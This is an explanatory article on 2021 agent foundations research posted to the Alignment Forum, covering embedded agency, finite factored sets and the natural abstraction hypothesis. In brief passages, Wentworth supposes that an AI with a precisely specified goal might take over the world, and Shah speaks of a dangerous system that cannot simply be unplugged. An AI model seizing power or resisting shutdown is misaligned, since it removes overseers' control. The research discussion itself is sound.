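# Agent foundations and conceptual alignment research on the Alignment Forum in 2021

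## What conceptual alignment researchers were trying to do in 2021

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers want, including systems more capable than any person. Much of the work on it is experimental, with researchers training models, testing them, and changing the training. Agent foundations is a smaller and more mathematical branch that studies what an agent is and how one reasons, in the hope that clear answers would make alignment tractable. It is part of conceptual alignment research, which relies on argument, definition and proof, with few or no experiments on AI systems.

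Three agent foundations programmes published on the Alignment Forum drew close attention in 2021. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced finite factored sets, a way to work out the order in which things happened. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed that very different minds would settle on the same abstractions. Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alex Appel, was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where every hypothesis the learner holds may be wrong.

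### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, after a trial version that summer. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The team that runs LessWrong, a community site about better reasoning and decision-making, built and maintains the Forum. The two sites share a codebase and a database, and Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where many more people can comment on them.

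The Forum restricted who could post. The site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, and working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. Members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. From August 2021, non-members could also submit work directly and wait for a decision. Shortly before its third anniversary, the Forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

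For this field, the Forum did much of what journals do elsewhere. The dataset behind *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) contains 2,138 Forum posts and 707 full-length preprints. Posts are usually shorter than papers, so these counts overstate the Forum's share, but anyone who skipped it would have missed a large part of the literature. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of that literature. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the same study, reports a long-tailed distribution of articles per researcher. Forum authors could publish without a referee's approval, and the FAQ described readers' votes as the site's version of peer review.

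### Why start from a theory of agents

The FAQ's reading list for newcomers began with a series by Garrabrant and a MIRI colleague, Abram Demski, about what the existing theory of agents leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an accurate model of it in her head, and her own decisions are part of what she is trying to predict. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent like Emmy.

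There is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. No computer program can run AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it.

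The "five-and-ten problem" is the clearest example of what goes wrong for Emmy. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code, and it decides by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove this much about a sentence can prove the sentence itself.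 So, given enough time to search, the agent proves P and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant did not expect anyone to build a robot like this. They argued that "choosing", in the ordinary sense of comparing what would happen under each action, stops making sense once an agent can reason about itself as part of the world. They sorted such puzzles into four groups: how to decide, how to model a world bigger than oneself, how to build a successor one can trust, and how to keep one's own parts from working against the whole. They compared the work to science rather than engineering. They thought that people building very powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts would be in a bad position, though they did not directly link particular puzzles to particular accidents. They also thought that ordinary progress in AI was unlikely to produce the right concepts.

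MIRI, the main organization doing this research, entered 2021 unsure what to do next. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that a project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project, which was mostly unpublished, had sought new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Soares could not tell whether it failed because of the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

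This judgment applied to the 2017 project, not to agent foundations, which MIRI researched alongside it. In the same report, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations work as its most interesting public research of the year: infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Still, MIRI, which spent over $7.4 million in 2020, had lost faith in its main project and was pessimistic about most of the alternatives too.

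### Three gaps in the standard theory

Each of the three programmes of 2021 starts from a problem that the standard mathematics of learning and causation can't handle. Understanding these problems requires some basic ideas.

A variable is a question about the world with a fixed set of possible answers, such as "did it rain last night?" Suppose Ana wakes up with a prior, or starting probability, of 50% that it rained. She knows that the street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 10% of dry ones, and that her neighbour carries an umbrella on 80% of mornings after rain and 10% of other mornings. She then sees the neighbour with an umbrella. The probability of rain and an umbrella was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of no rain and an umbrella was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so by Bayes' rule she updates her probability of rain to 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. Her probability that the street is wet also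 rises, from 50% to about 81%. If she had already known that it rained, seeing the umbrella would have left her probability of a wet street at 90%, because the umbrella and the wet street are conditionally independent given the rain.

A causal graph, in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, shows this with arrows from causes to effects, here from rain to the street and from rain to the umbrella. The arrows imply a pattern of conditional independences, and researchers can also work backwards from a pattern in data to the arrows. Two arrows that point to the same effect are especially informative. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet the lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer. Knowing the weather then doesn't help Ana predict whether the sprinkler was on. But once she sees that the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes her nearly sure it rained. When two variables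 are independent but become dependent once a third is known, the third is probably their common effect, and so came later.

Pearl's methods assume that somebody has already picked the variables. A doctor who records only total cholesterol will get muddled answers about heart disease, because the total combines a kind that raises the risk with a kind that does not. Two patients with the same total can face different risks, and the effect of lowering the total depends on which kind fell. More data on the total won't fix this; the doctor needs a different variable. In medicine, people eventually find one, but a system that learns from raw camera images has no one to give it variables like "rain" and "sprinkler". Garrabrant's finite factored sets address this gap.

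Nothing in probability theory guarantees that an AI system's variables will match ours. Someone who wants to protect a river cares about an object that does not appear in a list of water molecules, and the molecules in the river change from hour to hour. A system could predict the molecules very well and contain nothing that corresponds to "the river", or contain something that matches it on ordinary days but not in a drought. Demski and Garrabrant write that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, as the river does. They list as an open problem the "ontological crisis", in which an agent adopts a better model of the world that no longer contains the things it valued. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason for optimism that an AI system's variables will match ours.

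Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. For example, a learner might think a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and start out evenly split, when the coin actually alternates between heads and tails forever. The learner's confidence in the heads-heavy coin rises to 75% after each head and falls back to 50% after each tail, without ever settling. After every head, the learner gives another head a 62.5% chance, but the next flip is always tails. Over any stretch of time, the learner's predictions are still guaranteed to score at most log(1/prior) worse than those of either hypothesis, which here is one bit. That guarantee isn't worth much when both hypotheses are bad. Realizability always fails for an embedded agent, because the true world contains the agent and does not fit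 inside it. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability a learner may also misjudge averages, hidden variables and causal structure, and that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, unlike those for its predictions, all assume it. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without the assumption.

Even the basic complaint about AIXI was less well established than Forum discussions might suggest. The simplest way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails.

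### Would such a theory help?

Many alignment researchers doubted that simple equations could describe intelligence. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo used it for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum, which has an exact equation, than like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write down a simple formula for the fitness of a real animal. If intelligence is like fitness, searching for its equations may waste good mathematicians' time.

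Rohin Shah, who was more interested in aligning the machine-learning systems people were building, had related doubts. In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group, Shah was less confident than MIRI in crisp formalisations of intelligence and proofs of safety, and more confident that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up. In Forum comments, Shah argued that a loose theory, of the kind found in economics, can guide work one step away from it, but that over two or more steps its errors accumulate until it is useless. MIRI's theories were two steps from advanced AI, because they would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce the advanced AI. Shah did not object to conceptual work that was directly about AI safety, such as explaining why people might not be able to "just unplug" a dangerous system.

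The defenders did not all make the same case for this work, as Issa Rice showed by collecting their statements in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020). Demski said, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", but worked on agent foundations anyway because safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about what intelligence and agency are. Soares expected a basic grasp of something like counterfactual reasoning to help with many failure modes at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected the useful ideas to have very simple cores and did not expect the complicated theorems around them to carry over to real AI.

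Rice later turned the post into a paper with David Manheim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (an older MIRI name for much the same research), separate four arguments:

- **Incidental utility.** The research has some value for safety, with no claim that it matters most.
- **Deconfusion.** People must become less confused about agency before they can align anything, even if no exact theory results.
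- **Precise specification.** An exact theory would let people build at least one AI system that they understand from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** An exact theory would let people take any AI system, including one whose workings nobody understands, and foresee roughly what it will do.

Prediction is far more demanding than precise specification, because it has to work for every system, while specification needs only one good system to exist. Wentworth commented under Rice's post that he was mainly working towards prediction and expected the problem to be directly solvable. Kosoy thought prediction was too ambitious, since no general procedure can work out what an arbitrary program will do. She preferred three goals, ranked from most to least ambitious. Plan A is a practical algorithm with a proof or near-proof that it is aligned. Plan B is an impractical algorithm with such a proof, plus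 informal reasons to think a practical one resembles it. Plan C is enough theory to model every way things could fail and to argue that a given algorithm avoids them. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work, because they concern the system that people would eventually build.

Shah's doubt seems the hardest of these to answer, because it does not depend on anyone believing in a "true rationality". If the theory stays imprecise, somebody has to show that it can be applied to real systems in a few steps, and in this exchange MIRI's defenders mostly said they expected understanding to be useful somehow. Shah's argument is much weaker against an exact theory, and it is hard to know whether one exists without trying to find it. Manheim, commenting on the post before he became its co-author, suggested testing exactness by whether a theory's users can measure how much accuracy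 they lose at each step, which is a better test than how many steps the theory can survive.

Ngo wrote under the same post that he was "very excited" about deconfusion and only wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. He added that some of his earlier criticisms had missed what the researchers cared about. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he recounts that years later he signed an offer to do agent foundations research at an organisation named Resolution, which then withdrew the offer for reasons unrelated to the research.

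### How to tell what readers thought

Without referees' reports, anyone who wants to know how the field received a theory has to infer it from other evidence, such as comments. The number of comments is close to useless as a measure. Rice's post drew only eleven, but they included Shah, Ngo, Wentworth and Kosoy stating their own positions. A long proof may get even fewer, and a lack of comments can mean either that readers agreed or that they stopped reading early.

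Promotion to the Forum shows that a member or an administrator found a post worth reading. LessWrong's moderators also curate a few posts for wider circulation, which shows that they found those posts worth reading. Promotion and curation tend to happen early, often before anyone has had time to check the mathematics.

Shah's Alignment Newsletter is better evidence of understanding. Shah summarised recent work and usually added an opinion, so at least one capable outsider had worked through the argument. But he was only one reader, and he counted himself among the critics of MIRI's approach, describing them as "particularly me" in his draft summary of Rice's post. Any lack of enthusiasm he showed for a piece of agent foundations work may therefore reflect the general argument about distance more than a flaw in the piece.

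LessWrong's annual review has the advantage of hindsight, because users nominate, review and vote on each year's posts about a year after that year ends. The review of 2021 began in December 2022. Some of the written reviews are careful reassessments, occasionally by the post's own author. But most voters are not specialists, so a clear essay tends to do better in the vote than a hard theorem.

Later work by other people is the most convincing sign, because it takes someone months to do. It is also slow to appear, and in a field this small it can depend on whether two or three people happened to have the time and funding. If nobody extends a theory, the theory may be wrong, or it may just take half a year to learn.

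## Finite factored sets: inferring time without being given the variables

In *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk posted to the Forum in May, Garrabrant (2021) called Pearl's theory "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein", but said that it cheats a little because whoever chose the variables had already done a good part of the work of inferring time.

Feeding Pearl's method every variable that anyone could define doesn't avoid the choice, because many of those variables determine one another. For example, a shop's ice cream sales may depend on the temperature, which can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Once the Celsius reading is known, the Fahrenheit reading adds no information about sales, so a causal graph that matches the data can't have an arrow between Fahrenheit and sales. By the same reasoning, it can't have one between Celsius and sales. But a graph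 without either arrow implies that sales are unrelated to temperature, so no graph over these three variables matches the data.

Garrabrant started instead from a bare set of possible outcomes, on which every variable has equal standing.

### Factors and histories

A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap. It amounts to the same thing as a variable, with the parts as the possible answers. On the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the question "is the number even?" is the partition {0, 2} | {1, 3}. A factorization is a set of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four:

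- "Which number is it?" alone: {0} | {1} | {2} | {3}
- Small or large, and even or odd: {0, 1} | {2, 3} with {0, 2} | {1, 3}
- Small or large, and outer or inner: {0, 1} | {2, 3} with {0, 3} | {1, 2}
- Even or odd, and outer or inner: {0, 2} | {1, 3} with {0, 3} | {1, 2}

The three two-way questions together don't form a factorization, because no number is small, even and inner. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations, and the questions in the factorization are its factors. A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, while a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't include the number of factorizations for each set size, and added the sequence.

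The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are size (small or large) and parity (even or odd), the history of parity is just parity. The history of "is it inner?" is both factors, because neither determines the answer alone. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also has at least one more factor. So parity is strictly before "is it inner?".

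Garrabrant used Conway's Game of Life to illustrate why this deserves to be called time. In the game, each cell in a grid lives or dies at each step depending on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells' starting states, the history of a cell's state after one step contains nine starting cells. The history of its state after two steps contains 25, including those nine, so the state after one step is before the state after two. Garrabrant compared histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

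The order depends on the factorization, though. If the factors of {0, 1, 2, 3} are parity and "is it inner?", then "is it inner?" comes before size. Garrabrant agreed with a commenter that a large Game of Life computation has an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, which all give different definitions of "before". Simply picking one would be the same kind of choice that Garrabrant objected to in Pearl's method, so the data has to narrow the options.

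### The fundamental theorem

Conditional orthogonality connects the framework to data. Learning the value of a third variable rules out some outcomes. The conditional history of X given that value is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, the factors must determine X among the remaining outcomes. Second, combining their values from any remaining outcome with the values of all the other factors from any other remaining outcome must also produce a remaining outcome. X and Y are conditionally orthogonal if their conditional histories share no factor, whichever value the third variable takes.

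The extra requirement matters when new information links the factors. Let the factors again be size and parity, and suppose Ana learns that the number is inner, so it is 1 or 2. Combining the size of 1 with the parity of 2 gives a small even number, 0, which she has ruled out. The conditional history of size therefore has to include parity as well as size. Size and parity are orthogonal, but not once Ana knows whether the number is inner, just as rain and the sprinkler became dependent once she saw the wet lawn.

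By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z exactly when they are conditionally independent given Z in every probability distribution on the factored set. A distribution on the factored set is one in which the factors are independent of each other. Garrabrant proved the theorem in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (September 2021) by writing probabilities as polynomials and studying how they factorize.

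Variables built from separate independent factors are independent. The converse also holds, and it makes inference possible. If X and Y stay independent whatever probabilities the factors have, their histories must be disjoint. But a scientist sees only one distribution, and so must assume that an independence found there is not a coincidence of the particular probabilities. Garrabrant calls this assuming "general position", and Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

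With that assumption, the scientist can turn a list of observed independences and dependences into a list of facts about histories. The scientist then considers every model that fits the list. A model is a factored set together with a rule that assigns an observed outcome to each of its elements, so it can contain structure that never shows up in the observations. If X is before Y in every model that fits the list, the scientist can conclude that X is before Y.

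### Two switches and a light

Garrabrant's simplest example has two bits, X and Y. A staircase light with a switch at each end of the stairs can illustrate it. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. X is 1 if the downstairs switch is up, V is 1 if the upstairs switch is up, and Y is 1 if the light is on, so Y = X xor V. The switches are independent, with P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(V=1) = 0.2.

| X | V | Y | Probability |
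|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Only X and V are independent. The light is on with probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. If X and Y were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114, but the probability in the table is 0.24. If V and Y were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076, but the probability in the table is 0.14.

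Now suppose Ana can see the downstairs switch and the light but doesn't know there is another switch. With Pearl's method, she finds that X and Y are dependent, but she can't tell whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both. Garrabrant's method lets her consider any variable she can compute from X and Y, including V, which is whether the two differ. She finds that V is independent of X.

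In any model that fits, X, V and Y have histories H(X), H(V) and H(Y). Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V). But X and V are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(V) share no factors, and all of H(X) must lie in H(Y). The same argument with X and V swapped shows that all of H(V) lies in H(Y). V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor, which is in H(Y) but not in H(X). Hence X is strictly before Y. X isn't constant either, so V is also strictly before Y. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the model, so the conclusion holds in every model that fits, however much hidden structure it has.

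Garrabrant thought the same argument could help with a puzzle about concepts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its colour and number are independent. It is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Most people would say "blue" is a better concept than "grue", but it is hard to say why. Someone brought up with the other vocabulary could define "blue" as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1", which is just as complicated as our definition of "grue". Independence distinguishes the two concepts. Colour is independent of number, while grueness depends on both unless the probabilities are special. Colour and number therefore come before grueness in every model, and a system could discover this from the frequencies of the four symbols without being told which concepts to use.

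This works only if the colour and number are independent, which they wouldn't be if the printer made zeros blue more often than other numbers. Coming early is also only part of what makes a concept good. The temperature of a gas is an excellent concept, but its history can be enormous because it depends on a vast number of molecules. For cases like this, Garrabrant sketched another test, in which a summary of a complicated thing is good if, once an agent knows the summary, the remaining details are orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. Wentworth's natural abstractions are a different attempt to explain what makes a concept good.

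### What Forum readers made of it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the highest-rated comment under Garrabrant's talk, restating the theory for people who already knew Pearl's. A causal graph with N nodes is a model with 2N variables, because each node also has a noise variable, and the node's value is a function of that noise and of its parents in the graph. Finite factored sets keep the independent noise variables and drop the graph, so an observation can be any function of the noise. The history of an observation is the smallest set of noise variables that it depends on. Christiano was inclined to accept this as a good generalisation of Pearl's idea, but he disliked the name "finite factored sets", which he felt drew attention to the wrong difference. His restatement is probably the easiest introduction for readers who find partitions unnatural.

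A commenter called cousin_it doubted that the new relation had much to do with causation. In cousin_it's example, ten envelopes contain numbers. In one story, Alice looks into three and tells Bob, who then looks into the other seven. In another, Bob looks into all ten and tells Alice what was in three. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in both stories, because hers depends on three envelopes and his on all ten, even though she learned everything from him in the second. If Alice also looks into a special envelope that Bob never sees, her knowledge is no longer before his, but if she later forgets what was in it, her knowledge is before his again. cousin_it remarked that by forgetting, Alice would travel back in time and become the cause of what Bob knew.

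Garrabrant accepted part of this, and said it was partly why he spoke of time and not causality. In his view "what Alice knows" is only its information content, and the content of three envelopes comes before the content of ten. He thought this was the largest disagreement between his theory and Pearl's, in which two variables with the same information can sit at different places in a graph. cousin_it then asked what a scientist could do with the knowledge that X is before Y. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant replied, but he offered several partial ones. The most concrete was that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. This consequence is much weaker than what people usually want from a causal claim, which is to know what would happen if they intervened.

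The other objection concerned the inference itself. Let X be "this person is taller than the median" and Y "this person is older than the median", so that both have probability 1/2. Suppose that 30% of people are both, 30% are neither, and 20% are in each of the mixed groups. X and Y then differ for 40% of people. X is true and Y is false for 20%, which is exactly 0.5 × 0.4, so X is independent of "X xor Y". The argument from the staircase would therefore put height before age and, by symmetry, age before height. The same is true of any two variables with probability 1/2, however they are related.

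Garrabrant answered that such probabilities are not in general position, and that people should avoid them in this framework unless they have a specific reason. A scientist who used all the independences, instead of just one, would at least notice the problem, because no factored set fits all of them. cousin_it then asked which real situations are in general position. Garrabrant conceded that this depends on the structure one has in mind, and suggested adding symmetries to the theory so that it could handle fair coins. The difficulty is also practical, because two independent coins that each land heads 51% of the time are in general position, but it takes roughly ten thousand tosses to see that their xor depends on either of them.

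Shah's newsletter discussed the theory in light of the success of deep learning, in which networks learn for themselves which features of the data matter. A theory of causation that could use learned features would be valuable, but Shah noted that the applications that motivated the work had yet to be developed.

Many of those applications concerned embedded agency. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces one with a game of chess. A player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and the reply depends on the move, so the causes seem to run in a circle. Garrabrant suggested treating the prediction as a coarser version of what happens later. The prediction can then come before the move, and the move before the full result, which removes the circle. A causal graph has trouble here because the prediction and the result partly determine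 each other.

He also defined what it means for an agent to observe an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens, and if the event doesn't happen, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays out only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails still affects the heads case, because the payout there depends on whether it is the kind of agent that pays, so by this definition it hasn't observed the coin. Garrabrant described this part of the paper as speculative and expected some of its ideas to be dead ends.

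Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, returned to the talk for the site's review of 2021. He had thought about finite factored sets "a good amount" but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He was not sure why, though he put much of it down to his own dislike of combinatorics. Habryka is only one reader, but he was sympathetic and had tried to make the switch Garrabrant hoped for, from graphs to factored sets when thinking about agents and information.

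### Infinite sets and the years after MIRI

The September paper left basic questions open. Garrabrant didn't know whether a computer could always decide, from a list of independences, if one variable must come before another. A program can search larger and larger models for a counterexample, but if it finds none, there was no known point at which it could stop. For any finite set of outcomes, models beyond some size add nothing, because only finitely many patterns of histories exist, but nobody had found a way to compute that size.

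Garrabrant wanted to apply the theory to logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The same problem arises here, because pairs of such statements will often look like two fair coins, and no factored set fits that distribution.

The theory was also limited to finite sets, which ruled out continuous time and most of physics. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem would still hold with finitely many factors of infinite size, but expected it to fail with infinitely many factors. For example, in an infinite sequence of independent coin flips, "every coin lands heads" and "every coin lands tails" both depend on every coin, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two are always statistically independent.

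MIRI stopped supporting the work before anyone had published an answer. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI was now concentrating on persuading governments and the public to shut down frontier AI development. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that Demski had been out of a job for over a month. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) on LessWrong found the decision odd, since the point of pausing AI development is to make use of the extra time, and this seemed like the research to do with it. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko on the EA Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

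Two papers followed in December 2024. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and their co-authors recast the theory for causality researchers. Orthogonality became "structural independence", and "before" became "structural time". They showed how to turn any causal graph into a factored space with the same independences, in which one node's history lies inside another's exactly when the first is an ancestor of the second. The independences and ancestor relations are together enough to recover the whole graph. Factored spaces can also describe variables that determine one another, like the two temperatures.

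Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extended the fundamental theorem to infinitely many factors by fixing a reference distribution in advance and ignoring whatever has probability zero under it. At least one of "all heads" and "all tails" is then ignored, so Garrabrant's counterexample no longer applies. However, histories now depend on the reference distribution, and Mayer proved that for some variables no single history works for every distribution.

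Mayer also extended the staircase argument to ordinary numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben split a restaurant bill, with Ana paying whatever she likes and Ben paying the rest. If Ana's payment is independent of the total, and this is not a numerical coincidence, then her payment is an ancestor of Ben's in the causal graph. An observer can infer this from the two payments alone, without knowing who decided first. Mayer's April 2025 revision appears to be the latest substantial extension of the theory. It describes such examples as a toy setting and leaves a general method for discovering causes from data to further work.

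## The natural abstraction hypothesis: whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Garrabrant's method lets a system find variables for itself, but they might be nothing like the variables people use. In April 2021 Wentworth, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, began a project to find out whether they would be. His opening post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims:

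- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away. A complete list of the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules would be enormous, but its temperature, pressure and volume are usually enough to predict its effect on anything else.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people already use in everyday thought and language.
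- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

The claims can fail separately. Physical systems might have short summaries that people never use. Or people might share their concepts only because they have similar brains, in which case an AI system could end up with different ones.

Convergence would be most useful for alignment. If an AI system learns the same concepts as people, its designers don't need to define a tree or a river in terms of molecules. They can find the system's concept of a tree, see how the system uses it, and state goals in terms of it.

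Wentworth didn't think this would be enough to make a system safe. He wrote in the comments that if designers could specify exactly what they mean by "a strawberry on a plate", an AI system with that goal would produce a real strawberry but might still take over the world in the process. He also distinguished human values from the things people care about. He later thought there was at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain that human values are.

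The project aimed to build a tool that Wentworth compared to a thermometer. Given any environment, it would find the natural abstractions and present them in a standard form. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and check whether it identified concepts such as trees and cars. To build it, Wentworth first needed a way to calculate which information matters far away.

### The Telephone Theorem

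In the game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and by the end of the line the message is usually nonsense. Wentworth's main result of 2021 treats the physical world as a similar chain of messages M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which depends only on the one before.

1. Mₙ₊₁ can't reveal anything about M₀ that Mₙ did not already contain. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, which measures how much one reveals about the other, therefore never rises along the chain.
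2. Mutual information can't fall below zero, so it must settle at a limit.
3. At the limit, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain the same information about M₀. Someone who hears only Mₙ and someone who hears only Mₙ₊₁ will assign the same probabilities to what M₀ was.
4. Each listener can calculate those probabilities from one message alone, and the two answers always agree. So whatever survives about M₀ lies in quantities that adjacent messages share exactly.

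Information disappears when no such quantity exists. For example, if a bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance that it has its original value after n steps is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

| Steps | Chance of guessing the original | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 |

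A gas in a sealed, insulated box behaves differently. Here the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Any uncertainty about where a molecule started grows with each collision, until the starting positions no longer help predict the later ones. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot. These are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas. The messages can also be successive layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the room.

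There is a loophole, because information can also survive in many noisy copies, even if no two match. Suppose Ana cuts two pieces of string to match a third, with a typical error of 1 cm in each, and throws the original away. She then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. After 20 rounds, any one piece has a typical error of about 4.5 cm, but the average length in each round is much more accurate. Its variance is 1/2 after the first round, 1/2 + 1/4 after the second, and never reaches 1, so its typical error stays below 1 cm. The averages of adjacent rounds also get closer together, and in the limit they are equal. Wentworth suspected that every case of this kind involves an average, but had not proved it.

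The theorem describes the limit, which can be very far away. A bit that flips once in a million steps is still 99% reliable after ten thousand steps, which is effectively permanent for most purposes. One reader suggested asking how far information travels instead of whether it lasts forever. The same reader pointed out that everything a person can see counts as information from a distance, but a person's model of the world is much smaller than that. This second point is the more serious problem for the hypothesis, because abstractability requires that only a little information travels far. The theorem identifies what can carry that information, but does not show that there is little of it.

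### From chaos to selection theorems

Wentworth had hoped to make faster progress by running experiments. He began with randomly generated networks in which every variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. The shared information between two distant neighbourhoods, each with 110 variables, had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. Shah summarised this in his newsletter and took it as support for abstractability, but noted that it could not provide much evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

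The next step was to treat more realistic systems as approximately linear over small regions. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, from September 2021, Wentworth reported that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall". Chaos determines which information disappears, and it can't be recognised from a small region because it depends on how trajectories loop back from far away. A reader who tried one of Wentworth's suggested experiments, a simulation of particles bound together into objects, had a similar problem. The calculated effects of small changes exploded even when the objects looked stable.

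Calculating abstractions by brute force wasn't an option, because a table of the possible states of 100 patches of wood in a chair, with ten states per patch, would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The Telephone Theorem replaced the table with a search for quantities that two distant parts share. Wentworth also extended the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an older result in statistics. Roughly, if many variables are conditionally independent given a short summary, their distribution must have a particular form that a few functions can describe. He was still unsure how to apply it, but thought he was close to a program that could take in a simulation and output its natural abstractions.

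In December, Wentworth explained the purpose of this work in *The Plan*. The first main step is to become less confused about agency, and the second is to build an AI system that learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was only 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to find its basic questions and tools within about five years.

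After abstraction, most of the remaining work would be on selection theorems, which would show what properties evolution or training tends to produce and under what conditions. A neural network usually has many settings that perform equally well, but training more often finds those that cover a large region of the possibilities and still work if the environment changes slightly. There are informal arguments that this favours systems made of separate modules and systems that pursue goals. Wentworth wanted proofs, because an engineer who knows why modules appear can predict whether they will appear in a new kind of network.

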